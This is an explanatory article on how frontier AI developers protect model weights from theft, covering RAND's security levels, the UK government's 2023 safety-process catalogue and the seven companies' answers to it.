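# Model weight security in the UK frontier safety processes and the Seoul commitments

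## What are model weights, and why did the UK ask companies how they protect them?

Model weight security means protecting an AI model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, from theft and unauthorised copying. In the autumn of 2023, shortly before hosting a summit on the risks of advanced AI at Bletchley Park, the UK government questioned the leading AI developers on nine subjects, including model weight security. On 27 October it announced the companies' answers and released its own catalogue of safety practices, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made a related pledge. All these texts concern "frontier AI", which the UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) defines as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day.

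### Why one stolen copy is enough

A stored language model is mostly a very long list of numbers. Training adjusts them little by little, over an enormous quantity of text, until the model performs well. The final numbers are the model's weights. *One Way to Make AI More Secure* (2024), a newsletter from the American research organisation RAND, describes them as everything the model has learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model, or train it further to change how it behaves.

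Training a model costs far more than running it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND used an estimate of less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words, for running a model. Someone who steals the weights avoids the training costs, the data collection and the years of algorithmic refinement. The thief needs only computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit. RAND thought the architecture was harder to keep secret than the weights, and noted that an attacker might work it out from the weights.

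Stealing a file also differs from stealing an object because the owner still has the original. SecurityWeek, a trade publication, pointed out in its coverage of the RAND study that a skilled intruder can copy weights without altering anything, so the developer may never know. A developer that does find out cannot get the copy back. RAND counted one known case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta language model in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

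Theft of model weights is a safety problem as well as a commercial one because many safeguards run on the developer's own systems. A company that offers a model as an online service can see the requests coming in, cap them, close an account, or withdraw the model altogether. Inflection (2023), a start-up building personal AI companions, described such an arrangement to the UK government, with staff who watched for suspicious behaviour around the clock, "tripwire" systems that alerted on-call experts when a user seemed to be working systematically around the safety rules, and authority to block that user. These measures only work on requests that pass through Inflection's systems. If someone runs a stolen copy in a rented data centre, the developer has no log to read and no account to close, and withdrawing the model doesn't affect that copy. The copy does keep the tendency to refuse dangerous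 requests that developers train into the weights, but whoever holds the weights can try to train it out.

Much of a company's other safety work therefore depends on weight security. Inflection argued in its answer that testing a model before release adds to global safety only if effective security accompanies it. Google DeepMind (2023) called strong information security a critical safeguard for any model that could be seriously misused, because without it dangerous models could "irreversibly proliferate".

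This argument applies only to weights that a developer intends to keep private. As RAND noted, guarding particular copies is pointless after an open-weight release, in which the developer publishes the file for anyone to download. Whether to publish is a separate decision, which RAND thought should depend on whether the model's risks justify controlling access.

Policy focuses on the weights partly because they are easier to defend than the training data or the design, which a rival could also profit from. The weights of a frontier model run to terabytes, which makes bulk copying easier to notice, and most people who work with a model never need to read the full file. An engineer can memorise an architecture, and much training data comes from the public web in any case. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) took up the harder problem of protecting methods and know-how, some of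 which a person can pass on in a brief conversation. Protecting the weights stops an attacker from getting the finished model at once, but it leaves other routes open. For example, an attacker can query a model many times and train a copy on its answers.

### RAND's scale of protection

A company can truthfully say it protects its weights whether its security is weak or strong. A password, for example, protects them against a curious stranger but does very little against a foreign intelligence service. RAND tried to give the claim a fixed meaning by defining five security levels, SL1 to SL5, according to the strongest attacker the defences should stop.

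| Level | Attacker the defences should stop | Who that includes |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyists, and experienced hackers attacking at random |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks of moderate effort | Individual hackers, and capable groups for whom the target is a low priority |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Major criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
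| SL4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions in their standard operations | State-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | The top cyber-capable institutions in their top-priority operations | The few operations that the most capable states put first |

The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials and senior security staff at frontier AI companies. They listed 38 ways to get at weights, such as exploiting unpatched software, bribery and armed break-ins, and asked the experts to rate how feasible each was for each class of attacker on a scale from 1 to 5. They then assigned the defences against each attack to the lowest security level whose class of attacker scored above 1. Each level also includes the defences from all lower levels. The researchers adjusted the lists of defences through consultation, for instance to require several independent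 layers where any one might fail.

The step from SL2 to SL3 matters most for reading company policies, because SL2 doesn't cover insider threats, meaning people with legitimate access who steal weights or help others steal them. RAND called them one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2. At SL3, a developer reduces the number of people who can access the weights and requires the rest to work only through software that makes copying difficult. SL4 moves critical protections into hardware, including a physical limit on how fast data can leave the location where the weights are stored. At SL5, weights that aren't in production use stay on a network with no outside connection.

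In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was out of reach and that achieving it would probably require help from the national security community. It defined the lower levels as systems that can "likely" stop their attackers, but SL5 only as a system that someone could plausibly claim does so. The experts broadly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a determined major state. The upper levels are best read as a considered compromise among specialists, which nobody had tested against the attackers they name.

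RAND's newsletter announced the study on 30 May 2024, seven months after the UK catalogue and nine days after the Seoul commitments. RAND had published an interim report in 2023, but the companies had no settled scale on which to place themselves when they wrote to the UK government, so anyone who grades their answers by security level is applying the scale in hindsight. Later work has kept the study's terms. RAND adapted the framework to algorithmic insights in July 2026, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt to turn the top level into detailed requirements, takes its name from the 2024 study.

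### From the White House to Bletchley Park

The UK request had an American precedent. On 21 July 2023 the White House announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to voluntary commitments. The law firm Jones Day counted eight commitments and described them as non-binding in *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023). Under one of them, the companies would treat model weights as core intellectual property, according to *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. They would also invest in cybersecurity and in safeguards against insiders, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments*.

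Microsoft (2023) went further in its own list of commitments, dated two days before the White House announcement. It promised to encrypt weights in storage and in transit "where applicable", and to monitor its systems for unauthorised copying by insiders and outsiders. It also promised to support a licensing regime for the secure development of highly capable models, so at least one of the seven companies already publicly supported something stronger than a pledge.

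Britain opened formal talks with frontier developers and other governments on 4 September, ministers told Parliament in a statement on 19 September (*UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update*, 2023). One of the summit's five objectives was to settle what measures individual organisations should take. That month the Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, wrote to the companies asking them to set out their safety policies. The statement does not mention her letters.

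The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), the page that collects the companies' answers, says weights were on the list because the safety of an AI system rests on its security controls, which include protecting the weights. The government's introduction to the summit gives more of the reasoning. The government chose to focus on two dangers, misuse by bad actors and loss of human control over advanced systems. It warned that much more powerful models might arrive soon and could, by default, become available to people who wished the country harm. It also wanted the summit to help combat misuse by non-state actors. Stealing weights is one way for such people to get a powerful model that its developer had decided not to give them.

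The companies' American pledges shaped their answers to the UK government. OpenAI presented *Frontier risk and preparedness*, its contribution to the summit, as an account of its progress on frontier safety, including work under the July commitments. Microsoft (2023) marked which measures came from the White House list and which it had added independently. The UK government hoped that publishing the answers would show how companies were putting their safety commitments into practice. It was therefore both asking new questions and inviting companies to report publicly on promises they had made about three months earlier.

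Judging by the dates on the documents, Anthropic appears to have replied first. It gave its answers in a letter of 5 October, according to its *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries* (2023). A copy of OpenAI's answer (2023) is dated 26 October. The UK government announced the publication of the whole set on 27 October, in *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, and the summit opened on 1 November.

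The companies wrote their policies in answer to a letter from September, and Anthropic had finished its answer three weeks before the UK published its overview of safety processes. The UK government's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), a statement to Parliament on 9 November, reverses this order by describing the policies as a response to the overview. The companies had the government's headings, but there is no sign that they had the detailed practices the overview lists under each one. A measure missing from a company's answer is therefore weak evidence that the company considered it and declined.

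The documents also disagree on the number of companies. The UK government's press release of 27 October named six, which were Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. News reports that day also gave six, including LBC's *ChatGPT maker among AI firms to publish safety policies in transparency push* (2023). The government's policy page has the same date but lists seven, adding Inflection. Inflection's policy is dated 30 October, and the next day the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, called the company "a late addition to the list" in *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023). The government presumably added Inflection to the page without changing the date at the top. By 9 November ministers were naming all seven, the same group that had made the White House commitments,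 with Google represented by its AI laboratory.

Google DeepMind wrote that the Technology Secretary had asked about seven areas, but the government lists nine, and Anthropic and Microsoft also refer to nine. Google DeepMind's answer covers all nine under eight headings, merging the reporting of vulnerabilities with the monitoring of misuse, and adds a section on the benefits of AI. The UK government's *Policy Updates* (2023), on the summit website, linked to a Google DeepMind answer under each of the nine. The letter may have grouped the questions differently, or the figure of seven may be a mistake. The discrepancy does not affect weight security, since "security controls including securing model weights" is a heading in both Google DeepMind's answer and the government's list.

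Every step up to and including the Seoul commitments was voluntary. A company could have left Donelan's letter unanswered without breaking any rule. The catalogue was a reference for companies writing their policies and for the public reading them, and the UK government said it did not "represent government policy that must be enacted". OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) still called the company's promises at both Bletchley and Seoul "voluntary". From the start, when it introduced the summit, the UK government had welcomed voluntary steps that companies could take quickly and "on an interim basis" while understanding of the technology caught up. Some observers in Washington wanted this interim period to be short. In the Center for a New American Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence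 Companies* (2023), the think tank's Paul Scharre called the July pledges a valuable first step that had to lead towards binding regulation.

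## What did the UK catalogue ask developers to do about security?

The UK catalogue has nine chapters, one for each safety process. The security chapter is five pages long and sets out eight practices. Most of them would suit a bank or a power company as well as an AI developer. The passages that deal most directly with stolen weights are in other chapters.

### A menu for a handful of companies

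The UK government called the catalogue a "potential menu" for the few companies that build the most advanced models. The government said it was not "suggesting or mandating any particular combination of policies", and it thought the companies were best placed to decide which practices applied to them. Some ideas on the list might prove technically infeasible or undesirable. Most entries begin with a command such as "implement" or "develop", but developers would face no consequence for ignoring them. The list included both practices that some companies already followed and others that academics and civil society groups were still considering, and the security chapter does not distinguish between the two.

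The opening chapter covers responsible capability scaling, in which a developer decides in advance which safeguards each level of risk calls for, and prepares to pause if the safeguards are not ready. Six more processes come from the July 2023 White House commitments: testing models, sharing information, security, handling reports of vulnerabilities, labelling AI-generated material and researching risks. The government suggested two more that went beyond those commitments, on monitoring misuse and checking training data. Because security was among the White House commitments, all seven companies had already promised something on it, which left the catalogue to add detail.

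The government thanked four Oxford academics and nine organisations for their help, including RAND and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute in Oxford. It also showed the document to the companies before publishing it but did not say when, so some may have seen the detailed practices before they finished their own answers. A gap in a company's answer is therefore somewhat better evidence of a deliberate choice than it would seem from the order of publication.

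The government expected to update the list regularly because the technology was so new, but its page for the catalogue still gives 27 October 2023 as the only date.

### The eight security practices

In the chapter, the UK government asked developers to build in security from the start of design. It wanted them to treat security risks as "mission critical" where a compromised system could cause serious damage, such as physical harm or legal trouble.

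The catalogue asked developers to start with strong cyber security across the whole AI system, including its infrastructure and suppliers. A developer would check its suppliers regularly, hold them to its own standards, and get data, software and hardware from trusted sources. The government cited the SolarWinds breach, in which attackers reached many organisations through one software supplier. For model weights, the most important suppliers are the cloud companies whose data centres hold them. The government also wanted developers to test how well their models resist poisoning (tampering with the training data), model inversion (working out training data from a model's answers) and model stealing (often by training a copy on the model's answers).

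The catalogue next asks developers to inventory their models, data, prompts, software, documentation and test results, including any findings about unsafe capabilities, and to assess the value of each and protect it in proportion. It also asks them to keep track of versions so that they can return to a known safe state after a compromise. Rolling back repairs a model that an intruder has tampered with, but it does not recover a stolen copy.

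The catalogue asked developers to raise awareness of threats, largely by training senior leaders as well as engineers. The government pointed out that AI development and cyber security are different skills, and that building a team with both takes time. Developers should also model the threats to their systems by working out what could go wrong and how it would affect users and society.

The chapter's advice on incident response is little more than to draw up a plan and train the people who will carry it out. The government considered security incidents inevitable, but it gave no guidance on how to respond to the theft of a model. Conventional plans are poorly suited to this because they aim to limit damage and get systems running again, and a thief who copies the weights may leave every system running normally.

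In this chapter, monitoring mostly means watching the model. The developer measures performance continuously, because a drop could be a sign of an attack, and logs inputs, because some attacks rely on asking a model the same kind of question many times. These measures would help against someone trying to copy a model through its answers, but someone who copies the weight file directly never needs to send the model a question. To catch that person, a developer has to watch who reads the file and how much data leaves the network. The chapter mentions neither, although a generous reading of "system behaviour" could include both.

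The practice on secure use is mainly meant to benefit customers. It asks developers to tell customers which parts of security they are responsible for, make the safest settings the default, and deliver security updates routinely. It also asks developers to give legal protection to outside researchers who report flaws. The chapter comes closest to setting a firm condition when it says, under this practice, that developers should release models only after security evaluations. Because that condition applies at release, it does not protect a model from theft during training.

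The seventh practice combines physical, personnel and cyber security in a single process. The developer identifies and ranks its important assets, identifies threats, assesses the risks, records them in a register, and turns the register into a prioritised plan that it reviews regularly. These steps closely follow the general advice of the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), a British government body that helps organisations protect themselves against national security threats. According to NPSA's *Protective Security Risk Management*, an organisation should finish with "a clear, prioritised list of protective security mitigations". The catalogue uses the same phrase, and nothing in its version of the process is specific to AI.

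The eighth practice, on insider risk, asks developers to make a board member responsible for protective security. It also asks them to screen everyone with access to their assets, including temporary and contract workers, to a depth that depends on each person's role. Developers should set clear rules and reporting procedures, train their staff, and monitor people throughout their careers for security problems or personal troubles that might affect their work. This too follows existing advice. NPSA's *Insider Risk Mitigation Framework* is based on board engagement, the involvement of people from across the business, and a role-based risk assessment, all of which appear in the catalogue.

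The government included insiders because it thought recruiting them was an attractive way to get at valuable material. ProtectUK, a British police website on protective security, explains that as organisations improve their physical and cyber defences, bribing or persuading someone already inside becomes more appealing by comparison. A developer that followed only the cyber practices could therefore make attackers more likely to approach its staff.

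The role-based assessment is the most methodical part of the chapter, although the method is in NPSA's guidance. NPSA outlined it in *Role Based Security Risk Assessment* (2020), three years before the catalogue, and added detail in *Role-based Protective Security Risk Assessment Guidance* (2023). People who know the organisation's critical assets identify ways an insider could harm those assets, such as disclosing information, letting an outsider in, or sabotaging equipment. They score each act from 1 to 5 for both likelihood and impact, and write down the assumptions behind the scores. They then plot the results on a five-by-five grid to set priorities, and note which jobs would make each act possible. NPSA recommends repeating the review at least once a year.

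### What the other chapters add about weights

In the chapter on capability scaling, the UK government asked developers to assess risks before training a model as well as before releasing it, because training a high-risk system can lead to harm if the model leaks or is stolen. It added that even possessing some models may be dangerous, because the developer might be unable to stop "a bad actor obtaining the model weights". At some levels of risk, a developer might need security controls in place before its own staff begin using the model.

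The government left each company to decide how much risk was too much and what level of security would be enough. Together with the advice to prepare for a pause, these passages could amount to a strict rule under which a developer would not train a model of a certain power unless it could protect it, but the government did not state that rule.

The chapter on testing covers the risk that a model will be stolen or leaked if outside evaluators download it to their own hardware. The government suggested that, unless security was adequate, evaluators should work only through interfaces that prevent exfiltration, meaning the unauthorised copying of weights out of the developer's systems. It gave the ordinary online access that developers already offered as an example. Developers could also check evaluators' identities in depth, or watermark the copies they hand over.

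This conflicts somewhat with the rest of the testing chapter. The government also wanted evaluators to see versions of a model without its safety measures and to be able to train the model further, since people who obtained the weights could remove those measures and retrain the model themselves. But a thief would most want the version without safety measures. The government partly addressed this by saying that evaluators should do the retraining "securely", perhaps on infrastructure that the developer arranges.

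The chapter on information sharing suggests that developers report security incidents and near misses to the relevant government authority, including any compromise of their organisation or systems, and give priority to severe cases. A report could include when and where the incident took place, which models it involved, who was responsible for handling it, and how the developer might have avoided it. The chapter sets no deadline for reporting, and the government acknowledged that the relevant authorities might still be under development. The chapter also suggests that developers tell security agencies directly which cyber security measures protect a model during development, so that the agencies can look for weaknesses.

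The catalogue doesn't treat publishing weights as a security failure, but it warns that a developer cannot recall a model after releasing its weights and that users may remove the safeguards. It also says that openness has significant benefits for researchers, including safety researchers, and that these may sometimes outweigh the risks. It leaves the decision to release weights to the developer, as it does most other decisions. MIRI's commentary of 31 October 2023 approved of the request on security but argued that the government should have said explicitly that the world could not survive the open release of ever more capable models.

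### A recruited engineer

Suppose an engineer at a frontier developer works on an unreleased model and can read its weights. An outside group offers the engineer money for a copy. The table shows how each of the eight practices would apply to this case.

| Practice | How it bears on the case | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Systems and suppliers | Matters if the engineer works for a cloud provider or contractor | How thoroughly to check suppliers |
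| Assets | Puts the unreleased model on the list of things to protect | How valuable it is, and who may read or copy it |
| Awareness of threats | Helps colleagues and managers to recognise an approach | Which attackers the training covers |
| Incident response | Provides a plan for the day the company discovers the theft | What to do about a copy it cannot get back |
| Monitoring | Could reveal the copying, if it covers file access and outgoing data | What to watch, and what sets off an alarm |
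| Secure use by customers | Has almost no bearing | Nothing relevant |
| Combined security | Makes cyber, site security and personnel staff assess the same risk | Whether to plan for a hostile state, and how much risk to accept |
| Insider risk | Provides screening, reporting procedures and review during employment | Which roles to screen, how deeply, and when to withdraw access |

Screening does little if the engineer is first approached years after being hired. The insider practice therefore includes continuing review, which might pick up sudden debts or a change in behaviour, but this depends on a colleague noticing something and being willing to report it. The more reliable defence is to make it impossible for one dishonest engineer to copy the file, which is the aim of SL3, the RAND level meant to stop insiders. A developer following the catalogue could reach the same conclusion by listing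 the model as an asset, noticing that the engineer's job makes the theft possible, and looking for a measure in proportion to the risk. But it could also decide that a signed confidentiality agreement was proportionate without contradicting the catalogue.

For scoring impact, NPSA suggests factors that matter to the organisation, such as financial loss, reputation and the time needed to resume business as usual, though it also includes injuries and deaths among the public. But a developer whose weights have been copied can resume business immediately, and most of the harm may fall on people with no connection to the company. If the assessors think mainly about their employer, they will score the theft too low.

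A real case at Google resembles the example in some respects. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the software engineer Linwei Ding took more than two thousand pages of confidential information between about May 2022 and April 2023 and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. During that time, Ding was discussing a senior post at one Chinese technology company and then setting up another. The documents described the chips and software of Google's AI supercomputers, but the department did not mention model weights.

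A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The judge later threw out the espionage counts but upheld the others, finding the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and the evidence of collusion with the Chinese government insufficient, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing. The case is better evidence about insiders with outside business interests than about recruitment by a foreign state. It also suggests that an insider does not have to be especially skilful to steal trade secrets. The uploads went on for about eleven months, and the catalogue's advice to log a model's inputs would not have revealed any of them.

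An incident at OpenAI in 2026 shows why the catalogue put physical and personnel security together with cyber security. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026) reports that on 30 September the company found an audio recorder in the back of a television in an executive conference room. Prosecutors charged one of OpenAI's engineers with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. The room had no security camera when someone installed the recorder. OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken model weights. Network security would not have kept the recorder out of that room, and an outsider could have learned a good deal from conversations there about where the weights were and who could reach them.

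### How specific is the text?

The security chapter mentions model weights only once, apart from repetitions of its own title. The mention is in brackets, beside training data, in the one-line summary of the practice on assets. The full version of that practice lists models, prompts and documentation but not weights. The catalogue's list of key terms defines "users" and "safety" but not weights. Counting words is a crude test, since anyone protecting a model as an asset would presumably protect its weights too, but a closer reading of the content leads to much the same conclusion.

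The chapter does not name an attacker that the defences should withstand. It mentions hostile states once, alongside terrorism, as examples of threats that a developer may identify. A company could therefore say that it followed the catalogue whether it had prepared for amateur hackers or for a foreign intelligence service. It was possible to be more definite in 2023, as Anthropic had already published a scaling policy with security requirements for a future class of more dangerous models, which it called ASL-3. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) quotes the requirement that "non-state attackers are unlikely to be able to steal model weights".

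The chapter also lacks technical controls designed for weights, such as encrypting them, limiting how many people can read them, or capping the rate at which data can leave their storage location. Microsoft had already promised encryption in July 2023, so its voluntary list was more precise on this point than the government's catalogue. Weights suit controls of their own because, unlike research know-how, they form a single digital object, as RAND noted in 2026.

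The security chapter also lacks outside verification. Its practices rely on the developer's own board, risk register and reviews. It calls for security evaluations without saying who should carry them out, and the only outsiders with a defined role are researchers who find a flaw. The capability scaling chapter does recommend independent audits and other ways for outsiders to confirm that a company is following its policy. Those audits might cover security if the policy included security measures, but the government did not make that connection. MIRI made a broader version of this complaint, calling the lack of independent risk assessments a glaring omission and arguing that companies' conduct mattered more than their written answers.

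There are reasonable arguments for leaving so much open. The UK government wanted safety policies to be "proportionate and based on capabilities", so that a company with a modest model would not need extreme security. The seven companies ranged from a start-up such as Inflection to firms that ran much of the world's cloud computing, and a single list of controls would have suited them badly. The chapter also refers readers to guidance from the NPSA and the National Cyber Security Centre, which contains much of the detail. Those bodies can revise their advice without the government having to reissue the catalogue.

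*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) considers how specific each of the nine processes should be if it became a legal requirement. It places security in the middle, between broad principles and exact rules. General requirements are hard to write because security controls are complex and depend on how a company implements them. Researchers were also unsure which attacks on AI systems were feasible and which defences worked. Exact rules can go out of date and encourage box-ticking. These are good reasons for a government not to prescribe encryption methods or network designs in the first document of its kind.

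However, some of the same authors' reasoning counts against the catalogue. They argued that requirements should be more specific where a company's interests diverge from the public's. The theft of a dangerous model is such a case, since much of the harm would fall on people outside the company. They also noted that experts had recently written fairly prescriptive guidance on AI security, citing RAND's 2024 study, and thought this was possible because national security specialists already knew a lot about sophisticated attackers. Britain had such specialists in the two agencies whose guidance makes up the chapter, so it was better placed to be specific about security than about most of the other processes.

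Schuett and colleagues described the catalogue's practices as "fairly specific". Four of the five worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which had contributed to the catalogue, but the description is fair by their standard, since they were comparing all nine processes with the wording of a possible law. The security chapter is specific about activities, such as keeping a risk register, screening contractors and logging inputs. But it includes very little about the results these activities should achieve, so a developer can't tell from it when it has done enough.

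The immaturity of the field best explains the lack of a detailed list of technical controls for weights. Those controls were still developing in 2023, and a list might have become outdated quickly. Immaturity is a weaker explanation for not naming an attacker to defend against, because doing so sets a goal without prescribing any technology, and a company can change its methods as attacks change. Independent checks did not require new research either. The government already recommended them in the chapter on capability scaling, and could have extended them to security by adding a sentence.

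## What did the seven companies answer, and how were the answers judged?

The UK government's question on security appears above Amazon's reply in the company's *AI Safety Summit* (2023). The government noted that people could misuse model weights, access to a model, or some of the material used to build it, and that this mattered more as models became more capable. It then asked each company how it guarded against theft, damage or loss and made sure that only trusted people had access.

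When the government asked about monitoring misuse, it also asked companies for their response times and how they measured whether their monitoring worked. It made neither request about security, so a company could answer the security question fully without giving any evidence that its defences worked. Amazon wrote roughly a thousand words, while Anthropic wrote four sentences, the last of which was a link to a blog post.

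### Companies that already ran large clouds

Amazon, Microsoft and Google had long run data centres for other organisations. In their answers, all three mostly described their existing security and explained that it also covered AI.

Amazon gave the most detailed list of controls. Its staff log in with phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity that a fake login page can't capture. Programs receive temporary credentials instead of permanent passwords. Each person or program gets only the access its task requires (least privilege). No engineer can add code to a product until another engineer has inspected it. Amazon monitors its staff for signs of insider threats, and a team of former law enforcement personnel investigates any evidence of misconduct.

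Amazon controls access to its buildings in a similar way. Employees who don't work in a data centre every day must apply to enter and give a business reason. Their permission covers a limited time and only the part of the building they need. Before launching a product, the company runs penetration tests, in which experts attack a system to find weaknesses. It doesn't launch the product until it has dealt with every significant risk. It also writes playbooks for security incidents and rehearses them.

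Amazon's security answer mentions weights in only one sentence, where the company wrote that its logical and physical security protected its Titan models, "including their weights". The controls on the list presumably apply to the weights as they do to other confidential data, but Amazon didn't explain who could copy them. Its two-person rule covers changes to code. That would make it harder for an engineer to add a program that secretly sends the weights elsewhere, but it might not stop someone who already had permission to read them. Amazon also had less to protect, in safety terms, than some of the other companies. It judged that its Titan models added no safety risk beyond a baseline such as ordinary internet access.

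Microsoft was the only company to state outright that it encrypted model weights, both in storage and while they moved between machines. Encryption prevents a thief who steals a disk or taps a cable from reading the weights. It protects less well against insiders, because the weights must be decrypted before the model can run, and someone who controls that step may be able to copy them. Microsoft kept the qualification "where applicable" from its July commitments without explaining where encryption did not apply.

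Microsoft added that it used stricter controls where the risk was higher, for example to protect highly capable models. It didn't describe those controls or explain which models counted as highly capable. In a footnote to this passage, Microsoft cited its own July commitments, which contain the original promise but no evidence that the company had kept it.

Microsoft was more specific about the systems around the weights. It had a security programme for suppliers, gave staff time-limited access to data centres, and analysed access records for anything unusual. It had adapted its threat modelling to cover attacks specific to AI. Since July it had linked its internal standard for responsible AI to the security process that all its products must follow.

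Google DeepMind relied on the security of its parent company, Google, whose infrastructure it uses to develop, train and store its models. Google uses a "zero-trust" design, which checks the person and the device before granting access, even inside the company network. Google monitors its products and infrastructure around the clock. It has a dedicated team for insider threats and several red teams, which simulate attacks. Its engineers also use fuzzing, feeding software large amounts of malformed input to see what breaks.

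Google DeepMind's security answer mentions weights only in its heading. In its answer on capability scaling, the company wrote that it was strengthening its defences against the exfiltration of weights that posed significant misuse risks. It also described one approach it was exploring, in which it would assign each frontier model to a risk category before training, based on predicted performance, and then watch whether the model exceeded the prediction. Models in the riskier categories might need strict information security. This was one of the few attempts in the seven companies' answers to connect the strength of security to the danger of the model.

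### The newer laboratories

OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection had no cloud business of their own and no decades of corporate security to describe.

OpenAI mainly explained who held its weights. It said it shared the weights of its most powerful models only with Microsoft, its technology partner. Other companies used the models through an API, an online interface for sending requests to a model while its weights stay on the provider's servers. This claim is specific enough that a leak from a company other than OpenAI or Microsoft could disprove it. But API access was also how OpenAI sold its product, and it did not limit what OpenAI's own staff could do with the weights.

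Microsoft wrote that OpenAI was developing its new frontier models on Microsoft's supercomputers, and that people should read the two companies' answers together to understand the practices behind OpenAI's models in Microsoft products. An attacker could therefore target whichever company had the weaker defences. A joint board of the two companies reviewed the release of powerful models, but neither company explains in its security answer how they divided responsibility for protecting the weights they shared.

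OpenAI also gave more evidence of outside checking than most of the other companies. It underwent SOC 2 Type 2 audits, in which an independent auditor examines whether a company's controls worked over a period of time. Customers and other stakeholders could read the audit reports through an online portal. OpenAI also hired outsiders for penetration tests and ran a bug bounty, which offered people $200 to $20,000 for reporting security flaws. However, it presented the audits as a way to prevent the loss or misuse of personal information, and it did not make clear whether the auditors examined the systems that held the weights.

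OpenAI wrote in a different part of its submission that it was continuing to invest in "insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights", which is almost exactly the wording of the White House commitment. The examples it then gave were the bug bounty and a $1 million grant programme for cybersecurity research, neither of which is a safeguard against insiders.

Anthropic's *Security controls including securing model weights* names no controls. The company said it had consistently advocated stronger cybersecurity at AI laboratories and referred readers to its blog post *Frontier Model Security* (25 July 2023). The post mostly makes recommendations to the industry and governments, though Anthropic wrote that it was following them itself.

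Anthropic's main recommendation was two-party control, under which nobody has permanent access to the systems that matter most. An engineer who needs access has to ask a colleague, give a business reason, and accept a time limit. Anthropic wanted this to apply to every system involved in developing, training, hosting or deploying frontier models. It argued that large technology companies already used the method against insiders and the most advanced attackers, and that young laboratories could afford it too.

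The post also recommends two existing software standards: the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), from the US standards agency NIST, and Supply Chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA). SSDF sets out how to write software securely. SLSA helps a company show where software came from and that nobody has tampered with it. Anthropic thought both would transfer easily to AI because producing a model is much like producing software. Together they would give each model a chain of custody linking it to the company that made it. This would help detect a model that had been tampered with, but it would not prevent someone from copying a genuine one.

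Anthropic was more willing than most of the others to see its recommendations become compulsory. It suggested that governments could first require these practices of AI and cloud companies seeking public contracts, and might later regulate. But the post describes two-party control, SSDF and SLSA as practices that Anthropic "is implementing". When the company sent its answers to the UK government ten weeks later, its security answer included no update on its progress.

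Inflection wrote that it had "a high level of security", with internal restrictions on access to data and code and technical safeguards against unauthorised access, but it didn't explain what these were. The only specific measure it described was a bug bounty, which it was running as a closed pilot and planned to open more widely by the end of the year. It thought many of the groups interested in frontier AI companies might have serious hacking abilities, and it proposed that companies share what they knew about persistent attackers.

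### Meta and the weights it publishes

Meta (2023) was in a different position because it released the weights of some of its models for anyone to download. Its projects ranged from open research on public data to private models for consumer products. It wrote that it used computing environments "appropriately secured for the level of sensitivity of the project". All of these environments had physical security and some form of insider threat detection, depending on the risk.

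Meta made a stronger promise for the unreleased weights of frontier models. It would treat them as core intellectual property and give access only to people whose jobs required it. It would also run a "robust" programme to detect insider threats, matching the protection of its most valuable trade secrets, and keep the weights in a secure environment "to reduce the risk of unapproved release". The promise is mostly in the future tense and closely follows the White House commitment, which Meta quoted just before it. It covers only frontier models as the White House commitments define them, so it doesn't necessarily extend to every model that Meta kept private.

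Meta's security answer includes no measures for weights after publication, when guarding copies would be pointless. Meta described weaker tools in its other answers. The licence for its Llama 2 model came with a policy that prohibited certain uses, and people could report violations by email. When the government asked about monitoring misuse, Meta wrote only "See response above", referring to its answer on how people could report problems.

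Meta argued for publishing its models on the grounds that thousands of outside contributors help find and fix risks in open systems more quickly. It had released more than a thousand models and frameworks over the past decade under non-commercial licences, and it accepted that open licences did not suit every model. Its argument concerns whether to keep weights secret at all. It does not cover how to secure them before a release, when a theft would take that decision away from Meta.

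The weights of Meta's original Llama model had already leaked in March 2023, and the company later published the weights of several successors, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. In its security answer, written about seven months after the leak, Meta did not mention the leak or describe any changes it made as a result. None of the other six companies had such a well-known failure to explain. An account from Meta of what went wrong would have been more informative than another reference to the White House commitments.

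### The answers set against the eight practices

The table compares the companies' security answers with the eight security practices in the catalogue, which the UK government intended partly to help people read the companies' policies. "Concrete" means the company named a control, team or procedure that an outsider could in principle check, and "general" means it offered only an assurance or an intention. The ratings for Anthropic also take its blog post into account.

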